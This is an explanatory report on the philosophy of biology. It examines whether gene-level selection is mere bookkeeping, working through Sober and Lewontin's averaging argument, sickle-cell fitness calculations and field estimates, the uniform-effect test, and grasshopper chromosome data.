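# Genic selection as bookkeeping and the averaging-fallacy objection

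## What it means to call gene-level selection bookkeeping

Genic selection is natural selection for or against a single version of a gene, rather than a combination of genes, a whole organism or a group of organisms. Some biologists hold that all or nearly all natural selection is genic, a view called genic selectionism. Its best-known statements are George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) and Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The bookkeeping objection grants that biologists can describe any episode of selection by giving each gene a fitness value and following the numbers from one generation to the next. But this value is an average over the different circumstances in which the gene occurs, and according to the objection it records the result of selection without identifying the cause.

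The dispute is part of a larger one over the "units of selection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) distinguishes four questions under that phrase. The two that matter here are which entities interact with their environment in a way that makes some leave more copies than others, and which entities benefit from evolution in the long run. The bookkeeping objection is about causes, so it bears on the question about interaction. It would still stand even if genes were the long-run beneficiaries.

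### The genetic terms

A locus is a place on a chromosome, and an allele is one of the alternative versions of the gene at that place. One human locus holds the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The normal allele there is A and the sickle allele is S. People have two copies of this chromosome, so they have two alleles at the locus. This pair is the person's genotype, which can be AA, AS or SS. The phenotype is what the organism is like in its body, chemistry and behaviour.

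Fitness is the average number of offspring that a type of organism leaves, usually stated relative to another type. If pale moths in a sooty wood leave 90 offspring for every 100 that dark moths leave, a biologist can set the fitness of dark moths at 1 and pale moths at 0.9. The selection coefficient against the pale moths is the difference, 0.1.

Linkage is the tendency of loci close together on a chromosome to be inherited together. The human loci for haemophilia A and red–green colour blindness are near each other on the X chromosome, so a mother who carries both conditions on one X usually passes a son both or neither. Pleiotropy occurs when one gene affects several traits. *The causal pie model*, a paper that applies a method from epidemiology to evolution, gives the invented example of a mouse gene that makes its carriers either small with green eyes or large with blue eyes. Linkage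 and pleiotropy both allow a gene or trait to spread for reasons unrelated to its own effect on survival, so they come up constantly in arguments about levels of selection.

### Williams's average and Dawkins's rowers

Most genes affect many parts of the body, and many genes affect any one feature of it, so critics of Williams wondered how selection could act on genes one at a time. Williams answered that however much a gene depends on other genes and on the environment, "a given gene substitution will have an arithmetic mean effect on fitness". Dawkins (2018) quotes this answer with approval in *Foxes in the Show*. One can average the fitness of all the carriers of an allele, whatever other genes they carry. This mean exists even though interactions between genes make fitness vary from carrier to carrier.

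Williams drew the stronger conclusion that adaptation comes from selection acting independently at each locus, because one allele always has some selection coefficient relative to its rival and biologists can repeat the algebra locus by locus. Another reason he preferred genes to genotypes was that sexual reproduction breaks up genotypes in every generation. Socrates's genotype, for example, died with him, but copies of some of his genes may still exist.

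Dawkins illustrated the averaging in *The Selfish Gene* with a rowing coach who has to pick a crew from a pool of candidates. The coach puts the men into boats at random, races the boats, then reshuffles the men and races them again, for weeks. A good oarsman will sometimes lose because his crewmates are weak or the wind is against him. Over many races, though, the good men turn up more often in winning boats, so the coach can pick them out without testing any man alone. In the analogy, the oarsmen are genes, the boats are bodies, and oarsmen competing for the same seat are alleles at the same locus.

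A second version deals with cooperation. Suppose that some of the men speak only English and others only German, that both groups row equally well, and that a crew needs to communicate. Mixed boats then lose more often than boats with a single language. The coach doesn't know this and still credits each man with his boat's results. If most of the pool speaks English, a German speaker will usually be put in a boat where nobody understands him, and his record will suffer. The coach ends up with an all-English crew, or an all-German one if the pool was mostly German at the start. He has only ranked individuals, but the result looks as if he had chosen a language group as a unit.

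A simplified case with two-man boats shows how his rankings depend on the mix of rowers in the pool. Suppose a boat whose rowers share a language travels at 18 kilometres an hour and a mixed boat at 16. In a large pool that is 75 per cent English-speaking, an English speaker gets an English-speaking partner three times out of four, so his boats average 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 16 = 17.5. A German speaker's boats average 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 16 = 16.5. If the pool is instead 75 per cent German-speaking, the two averages are reversed, although every man rows exactly as before.

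For Dawkins, the example shows that selection of individual genes is enough to produce sets of genes that work well together. In *Foxes in the Show* he calls it a common fallacy to assume that selection must treat such a set as a unit. He argues that each gene does well or badly by its own compatibility with the others, and that the same is true of each of them. A critic can accept the coach's arithmetic and still point out that a rower's average reflects the pool of rowers as much as the rower himself. The boats were fast because two rowers were well matched, and the coach's list doesn't record matches.

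### The step from description to claim

In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin identified the inference they thought was wrong. It holds that because biologists can describe all evolution by natural selection with selection coefficients for single genes, it is "more parsimonious" to think that all selection is selection for or against single genes. This draws a conclusion about what happens in nature from a premise about what a notation can express.

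They object that this inference would make all selection genic, because every allele has a mean fitness however selection works. Even if selection in some species worked only by wiping out whole groups, it would still be genic by this reasoning. No observation could count against the claim. Parsimony is of little help here, because it is a way of choosing between rival hypotheses, and a description that fits every hypothesis is not a rival to any.

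This is awkward for Williams in particular, since he treated group selection as possible in principle but unimportant in practice, and accepted one case of it. House mice carry an allele called *t* that gets into well over half the sperm of males with one copy and leaves many males with two copies sterile. Small groups in which every male is sterile die out. Lewontin and the geneticist L. C. Dunn studied the case around 1960, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three processes revealed by their work and Lewontin's later model: selection between alleles in the making of sperm, selection between genotypes, and the extinction of groups. One can combine all three into a single mean fitness for *t*. If having such a mean made the selection genic, Williams would have had no group selection to accept.

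Dawkins has a defense that Williams lacks. In his later writing he called the contest between group and organism a factual dispute, but described his own thesis as one "about what we ought to mean when we talk about a unit of selection". A proposal about meaning does not have to be refutable by evidence from mice. But it then cannot be a discovery about what causes evolutionary change, which is how readers often take it.

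### Prediction and cause

Sober and Lewontin concede that the gene-level model predicts gene frequencies correctly. When the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg accused them of mistaking a mathematical model for a causal theory, they answered in *Reply to Rosenberg on Genic Selectionism* that it is genic selectionism that "confuses the computational adequacy of a mathematical model with a substantive causal theory".

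Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of is the usual way to put the difference. There is selection *for* a property when it causes its bearers to do better, and selection *of* whatever increases as a result, even if it did nothing to cause the increase. In the mouse example from *The causal pie model*, predators overlook small mice, and eye colour makes no difference to survival. There is selection for small size. Green eyes also become more common, so there is selection of green eyes but not for them.

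The same thing happens between genes. Suppose an organism has one copy of each chromosome and two linked loci. At the first, allele B gives a fitness of 1.1, compared with 1.0 for b. At the second, alleles N and n have no effect. For some historical reason, B and N mostly occur together.

| Chromosome | Share before selection | Fitness | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and N | 40% | 1.1 | 41.9% |
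| B and n | 10% | 1.1 | 10.5% |
| b and N | 10% | 1.0 | 9.5% |
| b and n | 40% | 1.0 | 38.1% |

Carriers of N have an average fitness of 1.08 and carriers of n have 1.02. N rises from 50 per cent to 51.4 per cent in one generation, as those averages predict. Yet replacing N with n in any of these organisms, with everything else unchanged, would not change its fitness. N spreads because it tends to occur with other genes that raise fitness, which biologists call hitchhiking.

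An equation from the evolutionary biologist David Queller shows where the number comes from. Queller, in *The gene's eye view, the Gouldian knot, Fisherian swords, and the causes of selection*, writes the fitness of a gene copy as

W = w + s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + s₁₂G₁G₂ + e.

G₁ is 1 if the copy is the allele of interest and 0 if it is the alternative, and G₂ does the same for a partner gene. Baseline fitness is w, the separate effects of the two genes are s₁ and s₂, the extra effect of having both is s₁₂, and e covers everything else. For a gene that copies without mutation, the change in frequency equals the covariance of G₁ with fitness, W, divided by mean fitness. N has no effect of its own and does not interact with B, so s₁ and s₁₂ are both zero. This leaves s₂ times the covariance between the two genes, or 0.1 × 0.15. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.05 gives a rise of 0.014 in N's frequency,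 all of it due to B's effect on fitness.

Williams's phrase "mean effect" obscures this difference. The effect of substituting N for n is zero, while the difference in average fitness between their carriers is 0.06, and the second number predicts the change in frequency. Queller defends the gene's-eye view but agrees that an allele's average fitness, taken alone, is a statistical quantity with no causal content. He thinks the gene can be defended as a cause only with a model that also includes the genes that travel with it and those that interact with it non-additively.

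The neutral gene example shows only that a gene can have a favourable average without being a cause. Genic selectionists would all say that there is selection for B, not N. The example leaves open what to say about a gene that does affect fitness, but whose effect depends on which other genes it occurs with. Most of the argument since 1982 has been about genes of that kind.

### Where the phrase comes from

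The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt introduced the charge of "genetic bookkeeping" in 1980, two years before Sober and Lewontin's paper. He argued that a table of gene frequencies and gene fitnesses correctly records evolutionary change but is not a theory of what produces it. Wimsatt saw this as one instance of a general weakness in reductionist research, in which researchers tend to simplify the surroundings of what they study and then forget that they have done so. A LessWrong post, *reductionist research strategies and their biases*, discusses his list of such biases, including treating fitness as a property of the phenotype, or even of the genes, when it belongs to phenotype and environment together.

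The worry predates the term "bookkeeping". In a 1959 address, the biologist Ernst Mayr complained that early population genetics had made evolution look like adding beans to a bag and taking others out. "Each gene was essentially treated as an independent unit", he said, in a passage reproduced by The Molecular Ecologist. In that address and a 1963 book, Mayr made two complaints that later critics have often conflated. One is that selection favours or eliminates phenotypes and does not act on genes directly. The other is that no gene has a fixed selective value, because an allele that helps on one genetic background may be nearly lethal on another.

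The complaint about phenotypes is weak. Dawkins agrees that genes do not "literally face the cutting edge of natural selection", but a cause can act through intermediate steps. If an allele makes a moth dark and darkness hides the moth from birds, we can naturally say that the allele helped the moth survive. The complaint about fixed values is harder to answer, because it calls into question whether the allele has a single effect for an average to represent. Williams replied that the mean exists anyway, and Sober and Lewontin's objection starts from that reply.

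### What there is to judge

Anyone told that selection acts on genes, organisms or groups has to judge whether the fitness values at that level identify a cause there or average over causes elsewhere. The calculation comes first, with the sickle-cell allele as the standard case, followed by Sober and Lewontin's test, which requires an allele to change fitness in the same direction in every context. That test leads to disputes over whether gene-level and genotype-level models predict the same things and whether an average effect can count as a cause.

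Wimsatt proposed a different test, based on whether the effects of genes simply add up. The philosopher Robert Brandon proposed another, based on whether the genotype is irrelevant to reproductive success once the phenotype is known. The report then covers the averaging of fitness across groups, Stephen Jay Gould's version of the bookkeeping charge, and the distinction between what is copied in selection and what interacts with the environment. Finally, it applies the same tests to machine learning, where the gradient that adjusts each parameter of a model is also an average over contexts.

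Sober and Lewontin proposed a criterion for averaging over genotypes, and Sober later proposed one for averaging over groups with the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Samir Okasha argues in *The “averaging fallacy” and the levels of selection* (2004) that the two criteria, taken at face value, are incompatible.

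## Computing a gene's fitness as an average: the sickle-cell allele

Sober and Lewontin's main example was the sickle-cell allele, S. A person with two copies (SS) has sickle-cell anaemia, which usually causes death in childhood without modern treatment. A person with one copy (AS) has sickle-cell trait, a much milder condition, and is far less likely to die of malaria than someone with two normal alleles (AA). Biologists call AS a heterozygote, because its two alleles differ, and AA and SS homozygotes. Where malaria is common, AS people leave more offspring on average than either AA or SS people, a pattern called heterozygote superiority. Whether S helps or harms a carrier there depends on the other allele.

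### The model

Suppose a very large population mates at random with respect to this locus, and selection acts only through survival from birth to adulthood. Let p be the frequency of A among newborns and q = 1 − p the frequency of S. Random mating is like drawing two alleles independently from a pool, so the newborns are AA, AS and SS in the proportions p², 2pq and q².

To find the fitness of A, follow its copies. Each AA newborn has two and each AS newborn has one, which makes 2p² + 2pq copies per newborn, or 2p. A fraction p of these copies have another A as their partner, and a fraction q have an S. Averaging over the two cases gives the fitness of A, and the same reasoning gives the fitness of S:

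w(A) = p × w(AA) + q × w(AS)

w(S) = p × w(AS) + q × w(SS)

The mean fitness of the population is p × w(A) + q × w(S). The frequency of S in the next generation is q × w(S) divided by this mean.

Now set the fitness of AS at 1, AA at 1 − s and SS at 1 − t, where s and t are the selection coefficients against the two homozygotes. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

w(S) − w(A) = s − q(s + t).

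The two alleles are equally fit when q = s/(s + t). The equilibrium is stable because S is the fitter allele and spreads when it is rarer than that, and is less fit and declines when it is more common.

Suppose the fitnesses are 0.85 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. Then s is 0.15, t is 0.8, and the frequency of S settles at 0.15/0.95, or about 16 per cent.

| Frequency of S | Fitness of A | Fitness of S | Frequency of S in the next generation |
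|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.852 | 0.992 | 1.16% |
| 15.8% | 0.874 | 0.874 | 15.8% |
| 50% | 0.925 | 0.600 | 39.3% |

Selection strongly favours S in the first row and strongly disfavours it in the last, although the three genotype fitnesses are the same throughout. When S is rare, 99 of every 100 copies are paired with an A and protect their carriers, but when S is at 50 per cent, half of its copies are in children with anaemia.

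Habibzadeh (2024) used values close to these in a computer simulation, reported in *On the feasibility of malaria hypothesis*. He assumed that malaria kills 15 per cent of AA people before they can reproduce, that sickle-cell disease kills 85 per cent of SS people, and that carriers have a tenth of the normal risk from malaria. In a population of 2,500 couples, the frequency of S rose from 1 per cent to an equilibrium near 14 per cent in about 50 generations, or more than 1,200 years.

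### Selection that leaves allele frequencies unchanged

Selection continues at the equilibrium. If the fitnesses are chances of survival, out of 10,000 newborns about 7,090 are AA, 2,660 are AS and 250 are SS. Malaria kills about 1,060 of the AA children and anaemia kills about 200 of the SS children. Each allele loses the same share of its copies, roughly one in eight, so their frequencies do not change.

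Sober and Lewontin gave an extreme, imaginary example of this in which both homozygotes die before reproducing, so all the adults are heterozygotes. Their offspring are AA, AS and SS in the proportions 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and selection changes these to 0, 1 and 0. The same cycle repeats every generation. Each allele stays at 50 per cent and has a fitness of 1/2. Because the alleles are equally fit, there is no selection at this locus by the gene-level measure, even though selection on the genotypes kills half of every generation.

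The alternation does depend on when one counts, since a biologist who looked only at newborns would find the same genotype frequencies every time. Comparing newborns with adults reveals the selection as a change in genotype frequencies, but the allele frequencies stay the same, as they would if a flood drowned half of the newborns at random.

*Selection on heritable heterozygosity but no response to selection. Why?* (Coulson and Clegg 2015) describes the same situation from the perspective of biologists who measure traits in wild animals. Heterozygosity can be heritable and selection can favour it, yet a population at equilibrium does not evolve, because none of its variation in fitness is additive. Anyone who tests for selection by comparing allelic fitnesses will miss it in such a population.

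### From genotypes to alleles, but not back

Sober and Lewontin's second argument is that genotype fitnesses, together with allele frequencies, determine the allelic fitnesses, but the calculation does not work in reverse. When S is at 50 per cent, genotype fitnesses of 0.85, 1 and 0.2 give allelic fitnesses of 0.925 for A and 0.6 for S. Genotype fitnesses of 0.925, 0.925 and 0.275 give the same allelic fitnesses. In this second population, one copy of S neither protects nor harms its carrier, and two copies are very harmful. The frequency of S would change by the same amount in both populations in the next generation, but it would eventually settle near 16 per cent in the first and fall towards zero in the second.

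In a footnote, they made an exception for loci with only two alleles. The exception works if one states every fitness relative to the heterozygote's. With AS fixed at 1, two genotype fitnesses remain unknown, and there are two equations to find them:

w(AA) = (w(A) − q)/p and w(SS) = (w(S) − p)/q.

Putting in 0.925 and 0.6 gives back 0.85 and 0.2. But we can state the allelic fitnesses on that scale only if we already know the heterozygotes' fitness. The method also fails with three alleles. Some West Africans carry a third allele at this locus, C, which makes six possible genotypes. Setting one genotype's fitness to 1 leaves five unknown fitnesses and only three equations.

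This argument concerns the allelic fitnesses of a single generation. In the two-allele model, knowing them at two different allele frequencies is enough to solve for all the genotype fitnesses, so a long enough gene-level record contains the missing information. Being able to calculate one quantity from another, but not the reverse, is also not enough to identify a cause. A teacher can calculate a class's average height from the pupils' heights but can't recover their heights from the average, because averaging loses information. That doesn't explain what made the pupils tall.

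### Values that change every generation

Their third argument bears more directly on causation. Starting from 50 per cent, S falls to 39, 33 and then 29 per cent over three generations, while its fitness rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.74 and 0.77. The biologist has to calculate each new fitness from the genotype fitnesses and the new allele frequencies. Sober and Lewontin took this as a sign that allelic fitnesses are effects of the selection process rather than causes of it.

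However, a quantity can change every generation and still be a cause, and genotype fitnesses are not always constant either. Gonçalves, Gupta and Penman (2016), in *Sickle haemoglobin, haemoglobin C and malaria mortality feedbacks*, modelled populations in which the death rate from malaria depends on how common S and C are, because carriers of these alleles may pass on more parasites. In their model, an AA child's risk of dying from malaria depends on the neighbours' genotypes, but being AA still affects that risk.

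The value changes for different reasons in the two cases. In the model by Gonçalves and colleagues, the danger to each child changes. In Sober and Lewontin's example, the prospects of each genotype (AA, AS and SS) stay the same from generation to generation, and the fitness of S changes only because the proportions of the genotypes change. This supports the critics' view that the allelic value summarises what happens to the three genotypes.

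### What field studies have found

The best-known estimates of the genotype fitnesses come from counting adults. In 1971 the geneticists Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Walter Bodmer published figures for 30,923 West Africans. The University of Washington's *Evolutionary Genetics (Genome 453) Homework 3 Key* works through them. The sample included 67 SS adults, compared with about 250 expected under random mating, and 5,482 AS adults, compared with about 5,070 expected. Dividing the observed numbers by the expected ones and setting the fitness of AS to 1 gives about 0.92 for AA and 0.25 for SS. A Macmillan textbook table based on 12,387 people gives 0.88 and 0.14 by the same method.

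Nobody counted the newborns, which weakens this method. As Memorial University's *Estimation of selection coefficients for the sickle-cell allele S* explains, one has to infer their genotypes from the adults' allele frequencies by assuming that these frequencies are at equilibrium. Fitnesses calculated this way must give an equilibrium at the observed frequency, so the Washington key is mistaken to treat the match between its calculated equilibrium for S, about 10 per cent, and the observed 9 per cent as very convincing evidence. The small gap comes from rounding.

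The method can make heterozygotes appear fitter when they are not. Suppose S gives no protection, all SS children die, and 10 per cent of the alleles in newborns are S. The adults will be 81.8 per cent AA and 18.2 per cent AS. Applying the method to these adults gives AA a fitness of 0.9 relative to AS, although AA and AS people survived equally well.

Elguero, Délicat-Loembet and colleagues (2015), in *Malaria continues to select for sickle cell trait in Central Africa*, tested 3,959 people in 195 villages in Gabon. Of these, 21.7 per cent were AS. None were SS, partly because the study included only healthy volunteers aged over 15. Assuming equilibrium and a fitness of zero for SS, they calculated a selection coefficient of 0.12 against AA. The comparison between villages is more informative, because carriers were more common where more people had the malaria parasite. The estimated coefficient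 was 0.093 in villages where fewer than 20 per cent were infected and 0.135 where more than 60 per cent were.

Carriers' survival advantage can be estimated without assuming equilibrium by comparing sick and healthy children. Hedrick (2012), in *Resistance to malaria in humans*, used data from The Gambia, where 7 of 619 children with severe malaria were AS, compared with 66 of 510 other children. Carriers' odds of severe malaria were about a twelfth of other children's. The size of the survival advantage also depends on the proportion of children malaria kills, which cannot be determined from the hospital data alone. If malaria kills 10 per cent of children, the advantage is about 9 per cent. If it kills 7 per cent, another figure that Hedrick cites, the advantage is about 6 per cent.

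Hedrick also gives fitnesses for Burkina Faso, based on a similar comparison, and for Kenya, based on each genotype's annual death rate. The Kenyan values exclude people with a second inherited blood condition that changes the effect of S. The table shows his values and the others relative to AS, along with the frequency at which S would settle.

| Source | Place | AA | AS | SS | Equilibrium frequency of S |
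|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | West Africa | 0.92 | 1 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Macmillan | Not given | 0.88 | 1 | 0.14 | 12% |
| Elguero and colleagues | Gabon | 0.88 | 1 | 0 (assumed) | 10.5% |
| Hedrick | Burkina Faso | 0.88 | 1 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Hedrick | Kenya | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 31% |

The estimates for AA are close together except in Kenya, but three of the five rows depend on the equilibrium assumption. The estimates also don't explain the frequency of S in some populations. Habibzadeh notes that S reaches 24 per cent in some African groups. If SS has a fitness of 0.2, AA would need a fitness of about 0.75 to keep S at that frequency. He suggests that S may also reduce deaths from causes other than malaria.

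Studies that follow children over time provide more direct evidence. Macmillan's *Survival analysis of sickle-cell genotypes* summarises a study of about 1,000 children in Kisumu, Kenya, in which carriers survived better between the ages of 2 and 16 months. In *The indirect health effects of malaria estimated from health advantages*, Uyoga, Macharia and colleagues (2019) found that carriers at Kilifi, also in Kenya, had about a quarter of the usual odds of going into hospital with malaria.

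A large survey in Nigeria found no such advantage in survival. Nnodu, Oron and colleagues (2021), in *Child mortality from sickle cell disease in Nigeria*, used genetic tests on 11,186 young children to work out the probable genotypes of older siblings born between 2003 and 2013. Among siblings with sickle-cell disease, 490 per 1,000 died before age five, four times the rate among AA children. Carriers had only two fewer deaths per 1,000 than AA children, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 62 fewer to 58 more.

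This result is consistent with a small advantage. But for survival to age five alone to give carriers the 12 per cent advantage estimated for Gabon, they would need more than 100 fewer deaths per 1,000, which is well outside the interval. Some of the benefit may come later in childhood or in adult life, and Nnodu and colleagues grouped AS children with carriers of C. Still, a coefficient inferred from allele frequencies, which built up over many centuries, may not describe selection today.

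The field studies also complicate the contrast between genotypes and alleles, because genotype fitnesses are averages too. A fitness of 0.88 for AA is an average over people who caught malaria and people who did not, in villages with different levels of infection. *Malaria protection due to sickle haemoglobin depends on parasite genotype* reports that protection also varies with the parasite's genes. If averaging over contexts stopped a number from describing a cause, genotype fitnesses would not describe causes either. The critics need to explain why averaging over partner alleles is worse than averaging over exposure to malaria.

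### Where the 1982 example has dated

Most carriers of S notice no symptoms, but Elguero and colleagues list several conditions that doctors have linked to the trait, including blood in the urine, damage to the spleen and sudden death during exercise. Sober and Lewontin described carriers as unharmed by S. The discrepancy does not affect the argument, because the fitness of AS already includes any harm from these conditions.

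The 1982 paper also says that selection would eliminate S once malaria is gone, but the decline would be very slow. If AA and AS are equally fit and SS is lethal, the frequency of S falls from q to q/(1 + q) each generation. Starting from 10 per cent, S takes 10 generations to fall to 5 per cent and 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to fall to 1 per cent. The decline slows because, as S becomes rarer, a larger share of its copies are in carriers, where selection does not act against them. The Washington key adds that S would eventually reach a low level at which new mutations replace the copies lost. Better treatment for people with SS slows the decline further.

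S therefore remains common in places with little or no malaria. The New York Times (2018) reports that early studies in the United States found some sickle-shaped cells in 8 per cent of African-Americans. Because of migration, sickle-cell disease now affects one in 2,400 births in France, according to Elguero and colleagues.

### How common heterozygote superiority is

Sickle-cell is an unusual case, though it is a standard textbook example. Hedrick reviewed the evidence for other cases in a second 2012 paper and concluded, according to reading notes titled *heterozygote advantage*, that loci with heterozygote advantage are a small minority in any species. One test found signs of balancing selection, which keeps two or more alleles in a population, in 60 of 13,400 human genes (0.45 per cent). Heterozygote advantage is only one form of balancing selection, so it may explain only some of the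 60, though the test could also have missed cases.

Even some other genes that protect against malaria do not fit the pattern. One is the gene on the X chromosome for the enzyme G6PD. Women with one deficient copy have some protection against cerebral malaria, but *Characterisation of the opposing effects of G6PD deficiency on cerebral malaria* questions whether this is enough to explain how common the deficiency is. Women with two deficient copies, and men whose only copy is deficient, are at greater risk of severe malarial anaemia.

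The balance between A and S may not last either. In Hedrick's figures for Burkina Faso, people with two copies of C are the fittest, and C would replace both A and S in about 5,000 years. CC is also the fittest genotype in the West African counts, but AC is slightly less fit than AA, at 0.890 against 0.898, so C could not spread when rare. Whether the textbook equilibrium is permanent therefore depends on a difference of less than 1 per cent, estimated by a method with the weaknesses described above.

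Some theorists think that heterozygote superiority is common but short-lived. One copy of a mutation with a large effect may bring a trait close to its best value, and two copies may overshoot it. Stephen Wright, commenting on a model of this kind, wrote that such temporary superiority may be very common and might explain why some favoured human alleles seem to have spread only part of the way through a population. Hedrick's review found no evidence for the idea beyond what its proponents had presented.

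How much this rarity matters depends on the claim in dispute. One well-established exception refutes the claim that all selection is genic, but a few dozen exceptions among thousands of genes would barely weaken the claim that nearly all of it is. The second and third arguments apply more widely. The fitness of A is constant only if AA and AS are equally fit, and the fitness of S only if AS and SS are, so at any locus where the genotypes differ in fitness, at least one allele's fitness changes with allele frequency. The sickle-cell case is unusual because the allele's effect reverses. Replacing an A with an S raises fitness from 0.85 to 1 if the other allele is A, and lowers it from 1 to 0.2 if the other allele is S. Sober and Lewontin based their test for genic selection on this reversal.

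## Checking whether a gene has the same effect in every context

Sober and Lewontin held that there is selection for a property X only if having X raises the fitness of every individual that has it, and selection against X only if having X lowers the fitness of every such individual. The comparison is between an individual's fitness with X and what its fitness would be without X, if it were otherwise unchanged. This is the uniform-effect test, and philosophers call the condition contextual unanimity.

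An allele's effect must have the same direction in every context, but its size can vary. An allele passes this test if it raises some carriers' fitness by 1 per cent and others' by 30 per cent. An allele fails if it raises fitness by 30 per cent in nine carriers out of ten and lowers it by 1 per cent in the tenth, even though its average effect is strongly positive. The sickle allele fails because the direction of its effect depends on which allele it is paired with.

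Sober and Lewontin treated the test as an ideal that populations can approach. The closer a population comes to a uniform effect, the more reasonable and less contrived it is to speak of selection for the gene. Without this allowance, hardly any gene would qualify, since almost any helpful gene will leave some unlucky carrier worse off. They gave no figure for how uniform the effect must be. Sober later relaxed the test so that a gene could have no effect on some carriers, as long as it helped others and harmed none.

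One of their examples, a trait whose best value is intermediate, shows how a gene can fall short, to varying degrees, of having the same effect in every context. Suppose that body size depends on two loci, each with a "plus" and a "minus" allele, so an organism has zero to four plus alleles. Fitness is 1 with two plus alleles, 0.9 with one or three, and 0.6 with none or four. Replacing a minus allele with a plus then raises an organism's fitness if its other three alleles include at most one plus, and lowers it otherwise.

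In a large, randomly mating population where 10 per cent of the alleles are plus, swapping in a plus allele helps in 97 per cent of cases. Where half are plus, it helps in 50 per cent and harms in the rest, although the allele has the same influence on size in both populations. The allele nearly passes the test when the organisms are small, but fails completely once selection has brought the average size to the optimum. Sober and Lewontin would say that selection then favours intermediate size and not any of the genes for size.

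### A lethal gene and its suppressor

Every gene depends on other genes to have any effect, so a test that disqualified genes for depending on context would disqualify all of them. Sober and Lewontin's test avoids this problem, as their example of a gene that is lethal unless its carrier also has a suppressor gene at another locus shows. Suppose the gene is slightly beneficial with the suppressor. In a population where every organism has the suppressor, the gene helps all its carriers and there is selection for it. In a population where none has the suppressor, the gene kills all its carriers and there is selection against it. The gene passes the test in both populations, even though its effect depends on the suppressor, because the suppressor's presence doesn't vary within either one.

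Suppose a biologist treats the two populations as one. The gene now fails the test because it helps some carriers and kills others, although no organism has changed. Biologists therefore can't apply the test until they have decided which organisms take part in the same selection process. If the populations live on separate islands and never meet, there are clearly two processes. If they interbreed freely, there is one, and the suppressor will soon be mixed throughout the combined population. But many real populations exchange a few migrants each generation, and the test provides no rule for these cases.

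Whether a genotype has the same effect in every context can depend on how selection processes are counted. In *Reproductive isolation and local adaptation quantified for a chromosome inversion*, Ayala, Guerrero and Kirkpatrick (2012) studied a malaria mosquito with an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has been turned end to end. Mosquitoes with one inverted and one normal copy were at a disadvantage in the savannah and at an advantage in the highlands. The effect is uniform within each habitat if the two are counted as separate selection processes, but it reverses between habitats if they are counted as one process.

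### Genes that pass

A dominant lethal allele kills any organism that has even one copy, whatever else the organism carries, so there is selection against it by any reasonable standard. But "having X" is ambiguous here, because one copy is already lethal and a second makes no difference. The allele passes the test if "having X" means having at least one copy, but if each copy is considered separately, it passes only under Sober's relaxed rule.

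Sober and Lewontin's example of real genic selection was the mouse *t* allele, which gets into more than its share of a male's sperm. It competes with the normal allele inside a single animal, so both alleles share the same body, other genes and surroundings. If 90 per cent of the sperm carry *t*, the chromosome carrying it benefits, not the mouse. This advantage occurs in each male with one copy, so it isn't an average over mice in which *t* does well and mice in which it does badly.

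However, *t* passes the test only because Sober and Lewontin treated sperm production as a separate selection process. It fails over the whole life cycle, because two copies often make a male sterile. Geneticists have also learned that *t* is a long block of chromosome, held together by inversions, in which several genes combine to produce the advantage. Selection still acts below the level of the organism, but not for a single gene in the narrow sense.

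### When fitness belongs to a pair

Sober and Lewontin also considered fertility that depends on both parents. The rhesus blood group is a familiar example. A rhesus-negative woman who carries a rhesus-positive baby can develop antibodies that, without treatment, endanger later rhesus-positive babies. She faces no such risk if the father is also rhesus-negative. Her genotype therefore has a definite fertility only in combination with the father's genotype.

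With two alleles there are three genotypes, and so nine combinations of mother and father. When fertility depends on the combination, a biologist can still average over fathers to give each maternal genotype a single fertility, just as averaging over partner alleles gives an allele a single fitness. If averaging over partner alleles is bookkeeping, so is averaging over fathers. By the uniform-effect test, the unit of selection in such cases is the mated pair, so Sober and Lewontin were never committed to the genotype as the only real unit.

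### The grasshopper *Moraba scurra*

Their most detailed data came from *Moraba scurra*, a flightless Australian grasshopper that Lewontin had studied with the geneticist Michael White around 1960. Two of its chromosomes, CD and EF, carry inversions. An inverted stretch rarely exchanges material with a normal one, so it passes from parent to offspring as a block and behaves much like an allele. CD has a standard form, ST, and a Blundell form, BL. EF has a standard form, also written ST, and a Tidbinbilla form, TD. The table gives the estimated viability, or relative chance of surviving to adulthood, for each of the nine genotype combinations.

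| EF chromosomes | CD: ST/ST | CD: ST/BL | CD: BL/BL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST/ST | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.834 |
| ST/TD | 0.670 | 1.006 | 0.901 |
| TD/TD | 0.657 | 0.657 | 1.067 |

TD fails the test because its effect on a grasshopper's viability depends on which CD chromosomes the grasshopper has. Viability falls with each copy of TD in grasshoppers with two standard CD chromosomes, but rises with each copy in those with two BL chromosomes. In grasshoppers with one of each, the first copy of TD makes almost no difference and the second is very harmful.

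The effect of the genotype ST/TD also varies. Compared with ST/ST, it is worse in the left column, about equal in the middle and better in the right. The effect of BL likewise depends on the EF chromosomes. In the top row, one BL is better than two, while in the bottom row, one BL has no effect and two raise viability from 0.657 to 1.067. If these figures are right, neither single chromosomes nor pairs of matching chromosomes have uniform effects, and the smallest unit that could have one is the combination of all four chromosomes.

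Lewontin and White used these figures to map how average viability would change with the frequencies of BL and TD, and the map raised a problem almost at once. A population under selection should climb to a peak on such a map, but the real populations all appeared to be on a ridge between peaks. With the values in the table, for example, all the chromosome forms are in balance when about 69 per cent of CD chromosomes are BL and 25 per cent of EF chromosomes are TD, but this balance is unstable. Selection would eliminate every form except BL and TD if both were slightly more common, and would eliminate TD if both were slightly rarer. Geneticists in Australia, Britain and the United States argued for years about why the populations stayed on the ridge, and eventually began to suspect that the problem lay in the statistics.

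Lewontin and White estimated viability by comparing counts of adults with the numbers expected under random mating, as the West African sickle-cell studies did. This method would make any population appear to be at a balance point, whether or not it was, so both sets of figures share this weakness.

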